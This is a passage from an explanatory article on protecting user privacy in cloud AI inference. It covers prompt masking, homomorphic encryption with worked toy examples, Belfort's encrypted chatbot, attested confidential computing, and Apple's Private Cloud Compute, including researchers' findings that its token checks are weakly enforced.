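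The two settings have similar names, but only the old one had built-in protection: Amazon didn't receive the recording of an ordinary command. Under the new setting, Amazon receives every recording, and owners have to trust its promise to delete them. They have some reason to doubt it, because in 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in civil penalties for keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely.

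Amazon explained that it was adding generative AI features that "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". It was about to launch Alexa+, a version of the assistant built on large language models. An Echo lacks the processing power for models of that size, according to an interview by Washington University in St. Louis with one of its experts. However, the change also applied to owners with no interest in Alexa+, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*.

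The hardware argument is also incomplete, because these Echo models had been recognising speech by themselves and could have continued to do so, sending only text to the larger model. They may already have been sending text. Gánem (2025), in *Amazon to End Alexa's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*, reports that transcripts of commands still went to Amazon under the old setting. If so, Amazon still received people's words, though not their voices, and the setting's name was accurate only in a very literal sense. Amazon might still have a technical reason to want the audio, since a recording conveys tone and hesitation that a transcript loses.

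Another exception in the old setting let the Echo transmit audio for calls, messages and announcements, according to Amazon's help page as quoted in Consumer Action Taskforce's *Amazon Echo changes terms of voice usage*. The article also cites press reports that, by Amazon's figure, 0.03% of customers used the setting. That helps to explain why Amazon was willing to remove it, but people who had bought an Echo because of the setting now had to accept the change, mute the microphone or stop using the device.

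A product is safer from this kind of withdrawal if the user controls the software. Someone who has downloaded an open model and a program to run it can keep both on a laptop for years, and Meta can't move the inference to its own servers. An app that updates itself lacks this protection, because an update can change where the inference runs.

### Masking the names before sending

If the model has to run on a server, the app can still send less data, and often the best way is to leave out what the server doesn't need. To draw a chart of the user's sleep, for example, the server needs only 30 numbers, which the journal app can extract on the phone and send without any of the journal's text.

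If the server needs the text itself, the app can mask it first. A program on the phone looks for names, phone numbers, addresses and other identifiers, and replaces each with a placeholder. Our example then ends "and haven't told [PERSON_1]". The phone keeps a list of which placeholder stands for which name, so it can change [PERSON_1] back to Dr. Brandt when the summary arrives. GovTech's *Mitigating Privacy Risks*, guidance from Singapore's government technology agency, recommends filtering prompts this way before they leave an organisation's secure environment. It also recommends filtering the model's answers, in case they contain personal details from elsewhere.

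A masking program that runs on the phone hides names before the text is sent, so no one who receives the text sees them. If the program runs at the gateway instead, the gateway receives the original text, and the user has to trust its operator's promise about what happens to that text.

Masking software will miss some identifiers. Simple patterns catch most phone numbers and email addresses, but names require a model that judges each word in context. Researchers have measured the error rate most thoroughly on hospital records, where US law lists the identifiers to remove. *De-identification of Patient Notes with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Dernoncourt et al., 2017) reports a system with a recall of 97.4% on a standard test set, meaning it missed about 26 of every 1,000 pieces of identifying text. On another set of hospital notes, it missed about 8 in 1,000.

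Those rates apply to each identifier, and a month of journal entries contains many, so the chance of missing at least one is much higher. Suppose a journal contains 40 identifiers and the program has a 97.4% chance of catching each. If errors were independent, it would have about a 35% chance of catching all 40 (0.974^40). Real errors cluster, because a program that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably miss it each time it appears. Journals are also likely to be harder than hospital notes, because their writers use nicknames, misspellings and phrases such as "the Thursday lady", which are rare in the clinical text the program was trained on.

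Masking can also remove too much. A program that mistakes the "Parkinson" in "Parkinson's disease" for a person's name may remove a word that the summary needs.

### Working out who wrote a masked note

Even perfect masking removes only the identifiers on its list. The sertraline, the dose, the day and the lack of sleep all remain, because a summary without them would be useless. Masking is therefore meant to hide who the text is about while leaving the sensitive details readable, and it works only if nobody can identify the person from the remaining text.

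Records with names removed can often still be traced to individuals. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that postal code, sex and date of birth were together enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Philippe Golle repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got 63%. None of these details identifies anyone by itself, so an attacker needs a second source, such as a voter list, that contains the same details next to a name. GovTech calls matching the two sources a linkage attack.

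Tables of data can be protected by formal methods such as k-anonymity, which requires each record to share its indirect identifiers with at least k − 1 others. A hospital might replace exact ages with ten-year ranges until every combination of age, sex and district fits at least five patients. This method is difficult to apply to a diary. An entry about a sister's wedding in Lisbon, a broken wrist and a new job at a school may describe only one person, and the app can't make those details vaguer without losing the story.

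Language models have made such clues easier to use. Staab and colleagues, in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), gave models comments from real Reddit users and asked for details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. Running the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool gave little protection, because the models could draw on turns of phrase and passing references that the tool left alone. A correct guess that someone lives in Melbourne considerably shortens the list of people they could be, though it doesn't identify them. Providers that receive masked text now have better models than those in the study.

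Often the provider already knows who wrote a note, however well the app has masked it, because the user is logged in to the chatbot under their own name. Masking then mainly protects other people mentioned in the note, such as Dr. Brandt. It protects the writer more when the journal company sends all users' requests through one business account and gives the provider no user names, although the text may still reveal who wrote it.

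A company that masks prompts should therefore avoid calling them anonymous. It could truthfully say that the app replaces names, phone numbers and addresses on the phone before sending a prompt, and state how many the app missed in a test on journal entries. Users could then decide whether that is enough protection for what they want to write.

### Adding up numbers without seeing them

Homomorphic encryption hides the content as well as the names. The phone encrypts the data and keeps the key, the server computes on the encrypted data, and the phone decrypts the result. With ordinary encryption, the server would have to decrypt the data before computing on it.

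Pascal Paillier's 1999 encryption scheme is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the user slept two hours one night and three the next, and wants to have a server add the two numbers without revealing either one to it. The phone generates two secret prime numbers, here 3 and 5, and publishes only their product, n = 15. All the encrypted arithmetic is done modulo n², which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 225 at each step.

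To encrypt a number m, the phone picks a random number r and computes:

c = 16ᵐ × r¹⁵ mod 225

The 16 is n + 1. For the first night m is 2, and if the phone happens to pick r = 2, the result is 158. For the second night m is 3, and r = 4 gives 154. The phone sends 158 and 154 to the server.

The server multiplies them. 158 × 154 is 24,332, which leaves a remainder of 32 after division by 225. It sends back 32.

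To decrypt 32, the phone raises it to the fourth power modulo 225, which gives 76. It subtracts 1 and divides by 15 to get 5. It then multiplies by 4 to get 20 and takes the remainder after division by 15, which is 5, the total hours of sleep. The exponent 4 is the smallest positive number divisible by both 3 − 1 and 5 − 1, so calculating it requires the secret primes. The last step also multiplies by 4 because 4 × 4 = 16, which leaves 1 when divided by 15 and so cancels the effect of the exponent.

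Multiplying the encrypted numbers adds the hidden ones because the hidden numbers are exponents of 16. Multiplying 16² by 16³ gives 16⁵, and decryption recovers the exponent. The random factors prevent guessing, and they drop out when the phone raises the result to the fourth power. With r = 4 instead of 2, the number 2 encrypts to 94 rather than 158, so the server can't encrypt every possible number of hours and look for a match, as it could with hashed phone numbers.

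With n = 15 the scheme protects nothing, since anyone can factor 15 into 3 × 5. Real systems use an n of 600 digits or more, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time with today's computers.

### From sums to language models

A server can also use Paillier's scheme to multiply a hidden number by one it knows. For example, 158 is an encrypted form of 2. Cubing it modulo 225 gives 62, which decrypts to 6, or three times two. But the server can't multiply two hidden numbers, which language models have to do constantly. When a model works out how strongly "sertraline" relates to "sleep", it multiplies numbers that both come from the prompt, so both would be hidden.

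Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication on encrypted data, and so in principle any computation. IBM Research's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption* credits the first plausible scheme to Craig Gentry in 2009. In these schemes, each encrypted number contains a little random noise, which grows with every operation until the number can no longer be decrypted. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, reduces the noise partway through the computation without revealing the number. Bootstrapping is slow, and long computations need it many times.

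Language models are difficult to run on encrypted data partly because they use functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions. The usual kind of encrypted arithmetic can't compute these functions directly, so engineers approximate them with long sums of multiplications. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) lists this among the main obstacles, along with multiplying large encrypted tables of numbers, and describes existing systems as "far from practical deployment".

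Smaller models are closer to practical use. Google has published demonstrations of models that work on encrypted data to detect credit card fraud, recommend content and spot network intrusions, and it reports their timings on a single thread of an ordinary processor. The journal company could conceivably use a model of that size to score a month of sleep data for signs of relapse, but not to write the summary.

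### Belfort's encrypted chatbot

The most advanced public attempt at producing the summary itself is Bel-0, a chatbot that runs Llama 3.1 8B entirely on encrypted data. Belfort, a company that grew out of a cryptography research group in Leuven, Belgium, released it on 30 November 2026. In the launch announcement, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, De Poorter (2026) says that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. De Poorter gives its speed as about two tokens a second, while Belfort's page on limitations gives 1.7.

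At 1.7 tokens a second, a 100-token answer (about 75 words) takes about a minute. That is slow for a conversation, but Belfort suggests using the system for jobs that can run overnight, such as classifying documents. In eight hours it could produce about 490 such answers.

They would have to be answers to short questions. Bel-0 accepts prompts of at most 128 tokens, and the prompt and answer together can't exceed 513. Our two-sentence note fits, but the month of entries, at 8,000 tokens, is more than 60 times too long. Bel-0 also keeps no history, so it processes each follow-up question without the earlier exchange.

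Serving one person at a time takes eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which are among the most powerful made for AI. If each rented for $4 an hour, a million tokens would cost over $5,000. Belfort estimates that letting several users share a processor could lower the cost to about $360 per million, or 2,800 tokens per dollar. Companies that host the same model without encryption have typically charged well under a dollar for a million tokens.

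The preview doesn't yet keep anyone's prompt secret from Belfort. According to Belfort's page on limitations, all users of the preview share a single secret key, and the company has published the seed, the starting value from which anyone can generate that key. A person who obtains an encrypted prompt can therefore decrypt it. This contradicts the launch announcement, according to which only the user holds the key to the answer. On its *Encrypted chat* page, Belfort invites visitors to ask "even what you'd never tell the cloud", but further down it rightly tells them not to submit real sensitive data.

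The preview uses a shared secret key, but the method doesn't require one. To compute on a user's data, the server needs a set of additional keys made from that user's secret key. These additional keys can't decrypt anything, but they take up about 45 GB, and with one secret key for everybody, Belfort has to store only one set. Some testers have already used Bel-0 with their own keys. Ordinary customers would have to upload their 45 GB once, which takes five hours on a home connection that sends 20 megabits a second. After that, they would send only about half a megabyte for each encrypted prompt.

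Even if Bel-0 were finished, the journal's user could instead run Llama 3.1 8B on a decent laptop, without a server. The model needs 5 GB of memory there and runs several times faster than it does encrypted on eight B200s. Encryption becomes worthwhile when the model is too large for the user's device, or when its owner won't let anyone download it. Belfort is designing successors with 27 and 70 billion parameters, and the larger would need 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is too much for phones and most laptops. The company hopes that by 2029 special hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. Belfort has hardware to sell, but its forecast is less far-fetched than it would have been a year ago, because Bel-0 has gone from minutes per token to two tokens a second.

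Some gaps would remain even if encrypted processing were fast. The server's operator can still see when a request arrives, how large it is and which network address it came from. The user also has to trust the app, which handles the note before encrypting it and holds the key. And although the operator can't read the note, it could run a cheaper model than the one the user asked for and return a correctly encrypted result, with nothing in the answer to prove which model had produced it.

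## Cloud machines that prove what software they run

In attested inference, a machine on the server side proves to the user's device which program it is running before it decrypts the prompt. Unlike computing on encrypted text, this lets the provider use a model of any size and run it at close to full speed. But the user has to trust the makers of the chips and the program inside the machine, and somebody has to have read that program.

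### How the hardware shuts out its owner

Cloud companies usually divide each server into virtual machines, simulated computers that customers rent. A control program, the hypervisor, manages them and can normally read all their memory. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. An administrator who copies that memory while an AI model is summarising a user's journal gets encrypted data. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

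Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Nvidia's confidential computing mode does this. The mode encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU and, in machines with several GPUs, between the GPUs. The GPU also produces its own attestation and releases the session keys only after that attestation passes its checks.

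The program inside could still save every journal entry or send it to an advertiser, so the user's device needs to check which program is running.

### From startup to encrypted prompt

Suppose the journal company has rented such a machine, and the app is about to send it a month of entries.

When the machine starts, it hashes its software before running it. Often, code built into the chip hashes the next program, which hashes the one after it, and so on until the whole system is running. The result is the measurement. If someone at the journal company adds a single line that logs prompts, the measurement changes completely. Software that the machine loads later can be left out of the measurement, so a well-designed system blocks new code after startup.

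The machine then generates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that key never leaves the protected hardware. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key, using a key certified by its manufacturer. Without the signature, any server could copy the right measurement from the public log and present it as its own. If the statement left out the public key, the company could forward a genuine signed statement from a machine running the expected software and attach the key of a second machine that logs everything. The app would accept the statement and encrypt the journal with the second machine's key.

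The attestation also has to be fresh. Otherwise an attacker who extracted a private key from last year's software could keep presenting last year's attestation. To prevent this, apps commonly send a random number that the chip must include in its attestation.

Solstone, an open-source journal program, normally runs its model on the user's own computer, but it can send work to rented machines in Microsoft's cloud if that computer is too old. *Confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) reports that the cloud machine signs a second statement over a value that both ends derive from the live encrypted connection. This lets the journal confirm that the connection ends inside the machine it has just checked.

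The app next checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificates, since an attacker could otherwise sign with their own key. It should also check that the chip's firmware is recent and that the manufacturer hasn't revoked the certificate, because genuine chips can have known flaws. The solstone journal enforces a minimum firmware version but doesn't yet check AMD's list of revoked certificates. If someone extracted the signing key from an AMD chip and AMD revoked its certificate, the journal would still accept statements signed with that key.

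At this point, the app has verified that a genuine chip started software with a particular measurement. It looks for that measurement in the transparency log and, if it finds it, encrypts the entries to the public key and sends them. If any check fails, the app has to stop without sending anything, as solstone's journal does. If it switched to an ordinary server instead, an attacker could get at the journal by disrupting the check.

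### What the log is for

Without a log, the journal company could write a special version of the program for one user, perhaps under a court order, and that user's phone would receive a valid attestation for it. A log prevents the company from doing this secretly, because the phone accepts only publicly listed versions.

The company must also be unable to remove an entry afterwards without being noticed. Many logs ensure this with a tree of hashes. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results for A and B together, and those for C and D together. It then hashes these two results into a top hash. Changing or deleting any entry changes the top hash, so observers who have saved the old one will notice.

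To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends the phone the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The phone hashes C and uses all three hashes to recompute the top hash. The proof stays short as the log grows. A log with a million entries needs only 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

A company that runs its own log could still show one version of the log to a single user and another to researchers. To catch this, phones and outside observers have to compare top hashes, or an independent organisation has to sign them.

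Solstone has no public log yet. Its developers compile the accepted measurements into the journal program, so they can't change the list without releasing a new version to everyone. That makes an exception harder to hide, but jer and extro acknowledge they control all the keys that sign their public records. They plan to add a log that someone else holds, but haven't set a date.

### Someone still has to read the program

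A program that copies every journal entry to the marketing department could pass all of these checks. Its measurement would be in the public log, but nobody would notice the copying until someone examined the program itself.

How hard it is for outsiders to check what the software does depends on what the company publishes. If it publishes only measurements, they can tell when the software changes but not what it does. If it publishes the binary, the form of the program that the machine runs, they can analyze it, but this is slow because the binary lacks the source code's comments and often its function and variable names. Source code is much easier to read, but the reader also needs to know that the company built the running program from that source.

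A reproducible build provides this link, because outsiders can compile the source code themselves and compare the hash of the result with the log. Ordinary builds usually fail this test. Compilers insert dates and folder names, or process files in a different order each time, so two people who compile identical source code get different hashes. Developers have to specify the exact version of every tool and remove these variations.

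The solstone developers publish their build recipe with every input fixed by its hash. Anyone can recompute the measurements that the system image determines, although no outsider has yet rebuilt the image. A program can contain mistakes even after people have read it. In November 2026 the developers replaced an image that had two security flaws, but the old one kept serving journals while users updated, and its attestations were still valid. jer and extro explain that the hardware evidence covers only what the machine booted, not what the software does afterwards.

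### Inside Apple's Private Cloud Compute

If the journal's user keeps their entries in Apple's Notes and chooses Summarize, the text goes to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in June 2024. Unlike companies that rent virtual machines, Apple builds the whole server, or node, with its own chips and runs a cut-down version of the iPhone's operating system on it. A separate part of the chip, the Secure Enclave, prevents anyone from copying the keys that decrypt requests.

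Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists "stateless computation" as its first requirement, which means that a node keeps nothing from a request after answering it. The program that runs the model deletes the request's data after finishing the request. The node also periodically discards the areas of memory that handled user data, in case any remains by mistake. If an error writes a user's note about depression to disk, the note becomes unreadable at the next restart, because the Secure Enclave then replaces the disk's encryption key and never saves the old one.

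The restart rule is a much stronger guarantee than the deletion after each answer, which is only as reliable as the program that performs it. Dittmar and colleagues also point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a node to forget a request it has decrypted.

Apple also removed the administrator access that lets engineers and intruders copy prompts from an ordinary server. Its nodes have no remote login or debugging tools. They also have no general logging system, so only types of log entry that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave the node. Each node runs only code from a signed list that it loads at startup, so an engineer can't add the missing tools later.

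Phones and Macs encrypt requests only to nodes whose measurements match a release in Apple's log. Apple has up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software itself, so a harmful release could process people's data for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple would probably get caught eventually, because it couldn't erase the log entry.

Apple gives researchers the binaries of every production release but only part of the source code. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the published parts, which include the software that creates and checks attestations and the program that filters logs. A licence limits what people may do with this code. Dittmar and colleagues complain that the builds aren't reproducible and that Apple has stripped the binaries of symbols, the names that would help a reader understand them. Their tests confirmed that a Mac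 and an iPhone follow the published protocol, apart from some deviations in how they handle access tokens. These tests are useful evidence about users' devices but can't establish what the nodes do.

Apple also makes the chips, certifies their keys, writes the software at both ends and runs the log. If it certified a rigged machine that reported an approved measurement while running something else, nothing in the log would look wrong. Apple tries to prevent this with a strict manufacturing process. It photographs each node's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. Users have to take this on trust, although Apple (2026) published an Ernst & Young report that covers its controls over preparing the machines.

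The security company Trail of Bits nevertheless called the design "exceptional" and ahead of most other cloud AI services in *PCC* (2024). That still seems fair, because an ordinary provider has the same power over its hardware and usually publishes neither its server software nor a log of it.

### Hiding who sent the request

A node has to read the note to summarise it, but it doesn't need the writer's identity. Apple therefore splits information about a request among several parties.

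The request first goes to a relay that another company runs. The relay can see the phone's network address but can't decrypt the request. It passes the request to Apple, which sees the relay's address instead of the phone's. This technique, called Oblivious HTTP, works as long as the two companies don't compare their records, so the user still relies on a promise, but both companies would have to break it.

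Apple also has to keep strangers from using its computers for free. The simplest way would be to require a login, but then Apple would know who sent each request. IETF's *Private Access Tokens* (2021), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, describes a similar problem for a news site that lets each visitor read a few free articles. The site has to check whether visitors have reached the limit but doesn't need to identify them.

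Apple handles this with two kinds of token. The phone proves to an identity service that it may use Private Cloud Compute and receives a long-lived token, one for each user and device. It then presents that token through the relay to a second service, which returns a batch of one-time tokens. This second service limits how many it issues, so one phone can't send unlimited requests. Each request carries a one-time token on the outside, where Apple's gateway checks it, and the long-lived token inside the encrypted part. After these steps, each party knows the following:

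| Party | What it sees | What it doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | The user and the device | Any requests |
| Relay | The phone's network address, and the time and size of the request | The text |
| Gateway | A one-time token and the model requested | The text, the user and the network address |
| Node | The text and the long-lived token | The user's account and network address |

The node could link two requests with the same long-lived token to one device, but the token would not reveal whose device it is. The node also has access to everything the note reveals about its writer, including Dr. Brandt's name.

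### Signing a token without seeing it

The identity service knows who the user is when it issues the long-lived token. If it could recognise that token later, Apple could trace a request to the user's account. Apple prevents this with a blind signature, which lets the service sign a number without seeing it.

An ordinary RSA signature uses a public modulus N, a public exponent e and a secret exponent d. The signer raises the message to the power d, divides by N and keeps the remainder as the signature. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, dividing by N and seeing whether the remainder equals the message.

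Take N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose that the phone has picked 5 as its token. It also picks a secret blinding factor, here 2, and computes:

5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7 after division by 33

The phone sends 7. The signer raises it to the power 7, which gives 823,543, and returns the remainder, 28. The phone divides 28 by its blinding factor and gets 14. This is the signature on 5, as anyone can check:

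14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5 after division by 33

The signer has raised 5 × 2³ to the power 7, which gives 5⁷ × 2²¹. With these values of e and d, raising a number to the power 21 leaves it unchanged modulo 33, so 2²¹ is 2. The phone can therefore remove the blinding factor by dividing by 2, which leaves 5⁷, or 14 modulo 33.

The signer has 7 and 28 in its records. When someone later presents the token 5 with the signature 14, neither number matches those records. The signer can't work out the token from 7 either, because the token 2 with a blinding factor of 26 would also have produced 7. With a modulus of realistic size, almost any token could have produced any given blinded number. As in the Paillier example, the modulus here is far too small to be secure, because anyone can factor 33 and forge signatures.

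Blinding would fail if Apple signed each user's token with a different key, because Apple could then identify the user by checking which key the signature matches. The phone therefore has to make sure that everyone gets signatures from the same key.

### Making one stolen node less useful

The protections described so far rely on the nodes being uncompromised. Apple also planned for an attacker skilled enough to break into a node physically and read the requests it is processing. Such an attacker would want to steer a particular person's requests to that node.

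Apple's load balancer, which assigns requests to nodes, cannot identify the user making a request. It sends the phone a small set of nodes that are likely to be free, and the phone encrypts the request so that only those nodes can read it. Dittmar and colleagues describe the choice of nodes as random. Apple makes the slightly weaker claim that the load balancer gives priority to nodes that are ready, but lacks the information needed to single out a user. Outsiders can also check statistically whether it is favouring certain nodes.

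Suppose there were 10,000 nodes, the phone encrypted each request to 20 of them, and an attacker controlled one. These numbers are invented, because Apple describes its fleet differently and doesn't publish such figures. The attacker could decrypt 20 in 10,000 requests, or 0.2%. Someone who asked for one summary a day would have a roughly 52% chance of having at least one exposed within a year (1 − 0.998³⁶⁵). But the attacker couldn't choose whose summary it was, and could identify the writer only if the text revealed who they were. This design is therefore much better at preventing an attacker from targeting a particular person than at preventing all leaks.

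### The move into Google's data centres

On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some new requests on Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that these are the most demanding ones, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses tools. They run on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, alongside Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software may run, and its devices reject anything it hasn't approved.

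The trusted computing base becomes considerably larger. Users previously had to rely mainly on Apple's hardware and software, but now a serious flaw in Intel's, Nvidia's or Google's part of the system can matter too. Apple acknowledges this by counting everything from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application as part of the trusted base, instead of assuming that TDX will keep a hostile host out. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built the host software together as open source, so outsiders can inspect it.

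Two additions make it harder to add a tampered machine to the fleet unnoticed. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in its fleet. If compromising a component could leak user data, chips from at least two independent manufacturers must support the attestation, so an attacker who stole one manufacturer's signing key couldn't forge the evidence with that key alone. These measures don't protect against every flaw, such as a GPU that leaks the prompt.

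Apple called the first months a preview, during which it would be "gradually ramping" up to the full set of protections. Its announcement doesn't list which protections were missing at the start, so a user who sent a note that summer couldn't tell exactly which ones applied to it.

The service now does more than answer single requests. Apple's security guide, whose new table of contents ConductAtlas has recorded, describes an agent that holds conversations and keeps "bounded cross-request state". The 2024 promise that nothing remains after a response needs more careful wording here, because the agent has to remember the previous turn. The guide also covers "transitive trust", in which one node checks another's attestation on behalf of the user's device. The device then depends on the first node's software to do that check correctly, as well as on everything the device has checked itself.

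### How other services compare

Apple, Google and Meta run private AI clouds for consumers, according to the LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference*. Google's Private AI Compute handles requests too large for a phone. Meta's Private Processing does the same for WhatsApp's AI features, without giving Meta access to the messages.

The leading model developers are further behind. Anthropic published research on confidential inference in 2025, aimed at preventing theft of its models as well as protecting users' prompts. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026) describes Anthropic's newer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep stored data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. These safeguards control storage but don't prove what software processes a prompt.

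OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers in November 2026 and hasn't given a date for general release. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that it uses "attested confidential environments". A companion system scans for misuse. The diagram in OpenAI's *our commitment to zero data retention* shows that the company sees an alert's category and severity, but sees content only if the customer shares it.

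Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added attestation to its Model Vault in September 2026 at no extra charge. Model Vault gives each business customer a separate installation of Cohere's models.

| Service | Who can check | What code is public | What stays outside the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Private AI Compute | The user's device and outside auditors | Fingerprints of the software | Google controls the infrastructure and supplies the client software |
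| Meta Private Processing | WhatsApp on the user's phone, at each connection | Fingerprints of accepted versions; Meta promised at launch to publish some components | Meta writes the app that does the checking, and other firms make the chips |
| Anthropic's confidential inference work | Anthropic hasn't announced a check for customers | A research design | Not settled, because there is no announced product to assess |
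| OpenAI Private Inference (alpha) | Invited business customers | None mentioned in the launch reports | Alert categories and severity from the companion safety system |
| Cohere Model Vault | Business customers, with help from Intel's verification service | Checking tools; Cohere plans to open the serving software | The customer's own systems and keys |
| solstone journal | The user's journal program; anyone can recompute measurements | The journal program and the recipe for the server image | The user's network address and credential, and the size and timing of streamed answers |

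Of the six, solstone is the most open in the code it publishes, but Google and Meta are better at hiding who is asking. They use relays and solstone doesn't, so its operators can see the network address and login credential behind each connection. Its model server also keeps saved state from recent prompts until newer data displaces it or the machine restarts. That state is inside the protected machine, but the user may think the data is gone. These gaps are known because jer and extro published a list of them, and a service that publishes less can look better in a table like this one.

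According to Kerner, every answer from Cohere comes with an attestation report, but it is unclear whether the machine is checked for each request or only when it starts. A report that arrives with the answer is too late to protect the prompt unless the customer's software has already checked the machine. Cohere also registers its approved measurements with Intel, whose service confirms that the machine matches them. On machines with Intel processors, the customer therefore relies on Intel both to make the chip and to judge its evidence.

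Even the best of these services requires users to trust several companies. The LessWrong essay lists hardware makers, network operators and abuse-monitoring systems, and argues that private AI clouds therefore fall short of end-to-end encryption. The comparison is a little unfair, because an end-to-end encrypted messaging service can deliver messages without reading them. But the remaining need for trust is a good reason for companies not to call their AI clouds end-to-end encrypted.

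### What the protection costs in speed

Measured slowdowns range from about 1% to 40%, depending mostly on the software. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that protected H100 GPUs produced 4–8% less text per second. The loss shrank with longer inputs and more simultaneous requests.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger slowdown on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Under a fixed stream of requests, the first word of an answer took 21.8% longer to arrive with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 27.8% longer with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the slower, protected speed. Most people would read such figures as losses relative to the unprotected machine, which are about 15% and 17%.

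The delays they measured may not be typical of a normal chat. The average wait for Mistral's first word was about 280 seconds without protection and 341 with it, so requests probably spent most of that time in a queue. Even if encryption adds very little time to each request, those delays add up across a queue. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity and then testing with real traffic.

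Asad and Grunseid tested newer B200 GPUs, running the same models on the same server with protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their performance, while standard software lost 30–40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small loss, but they explain what causes the slowdown.

The GPU calculates just as fast with protection on, but the main processor has to send it each command through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 millionths of a second per command. In a small test program that imitated a language model, each step needed about 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long with protection as without it. Sending the commands in bundles reduced the slowdown to 4%.

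Using several GPUs adds a slowdown that bundling can't remove, because the GPUs have to encrypt what they send each other. A large model lost about 1.5% of its performance on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. These figures leave out startup and attestation time, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. They also leave out the extra engineering work caused by the protected mode, which disables the usual tools for diagnosing slow GPU programs because those tools could leak data.

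Even a 40% loss would be tiny compared with the slowdown from fully encrypted computation. Belfort needs eight B200s to run its small encrypted model. With attestation, the same eight B200s can serve a model almost 30 times as large at about 97% of their normal speed. Speed is therefore a poor reason for the journal company to send the note to an ordinary server, although it would still have to rent the right machines and build the checks into its app.

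## How attested services have failed

Suppose the journal company rents protected machines and its app checks each one before sending a note. The check confirms that a genuine chip has started a listed program. The company still has to assume that the service works as documented, that nothing outside the measurement changes its behaviour, that the provider has switched the protection on, and that the chip's signing key is still secret. Since the autumn of 2025, researchers and intruders have found ways for each of these assumptions to fail. In most cases, the app's check would have passed.

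### Servers that don't follow their documentation

Dittmar and colleagues tested whether Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles its long-lived and one-time tokens as documented. They extracted tokens from the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords and keys, altered or swapped them, put them back, and checked whether the service still responded.

The researchers copied a one-time token, used it for a request, then restored the copy and tried again. The token should have worked only once, but it worked between two and five times. They had restarted the Mac and invalidated the long-lived token to rule out a still-open connection or a new token fetched in the background. Expired tokens failed, as they should.

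Next they moved tokens from one Mac to another. The service still responded when they moved only the long-lived token, only the one-time tokens, or both. Apple's documentation describes a check that each one-time token comes from the long-lived token sent with it, which the mixed pairs should have failed.

They also overwrote parts of the long-lived token with zeros. A token of all zeros failed, so the node does examine the token. But requests still succeeded with the signature, the token type or the random number erased, and even with all three erased at once. The signature proves that Apple issued the token. Apple's published code includes a step to verify the signature, but Apple doesn't seem to have turned that step on.

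These three flaws put Apple's computers at more risk than users' notes. Someone who controls a Mac, has disabled its system protection and holds a valid one-time token could get some free computing, but couldn't read another person's requests. Apple's usage limits were also fairly loose. The researchers obtained six long-lived tokens in a row from one device and sent more than 40,000 requests in all. The missing signature check could matter more in future. Apple includes the long-lived token so that it can eventually block abusive devices, and an abuser could evade such a block by altering the token.

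A fourth finding concerns users' privacy more directly. In Privacy Pass, the standard on which Apple based its tokens, each token contains a random number. Apple instead calculates the number in a one-time token with SHA-256, a common hash function:

number = SHA-256(long-lived token followed by salt)

The salt is an extra value that the device stores with each one-time token. Anyone who has the salt, the one-time token and the long-lived token can repeat the calculation. If the result matches, the two tokens belong together, and so do any other one-time tokens that match the same long-lived token.

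According to Dittmar and colleagues, only the node that processes a request receives all three pieces, so the attacker would have to be Apple or someone who had broken into a node. The node can already recognise a device by its long-lived token. The salt would also let an attacker match the node's data to the gateway's record of one-time tokens, if Apple kept one. The attacker would still have only a series of requests from an unnamed device, but a month of entries that mention Dr. Brandt might be enough to identify its owner.

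The researchers found the salts on their own devices and the formula in Apple's published code. They inferred from that code that the salt reaches the node, and didn't link anyone's real requests. The salt is meant to let Apple check whether two tokens belong together, but pairs that didn't belong together also worked, so users seem to bear the privacy risk of a check that Apple doesn't perform.

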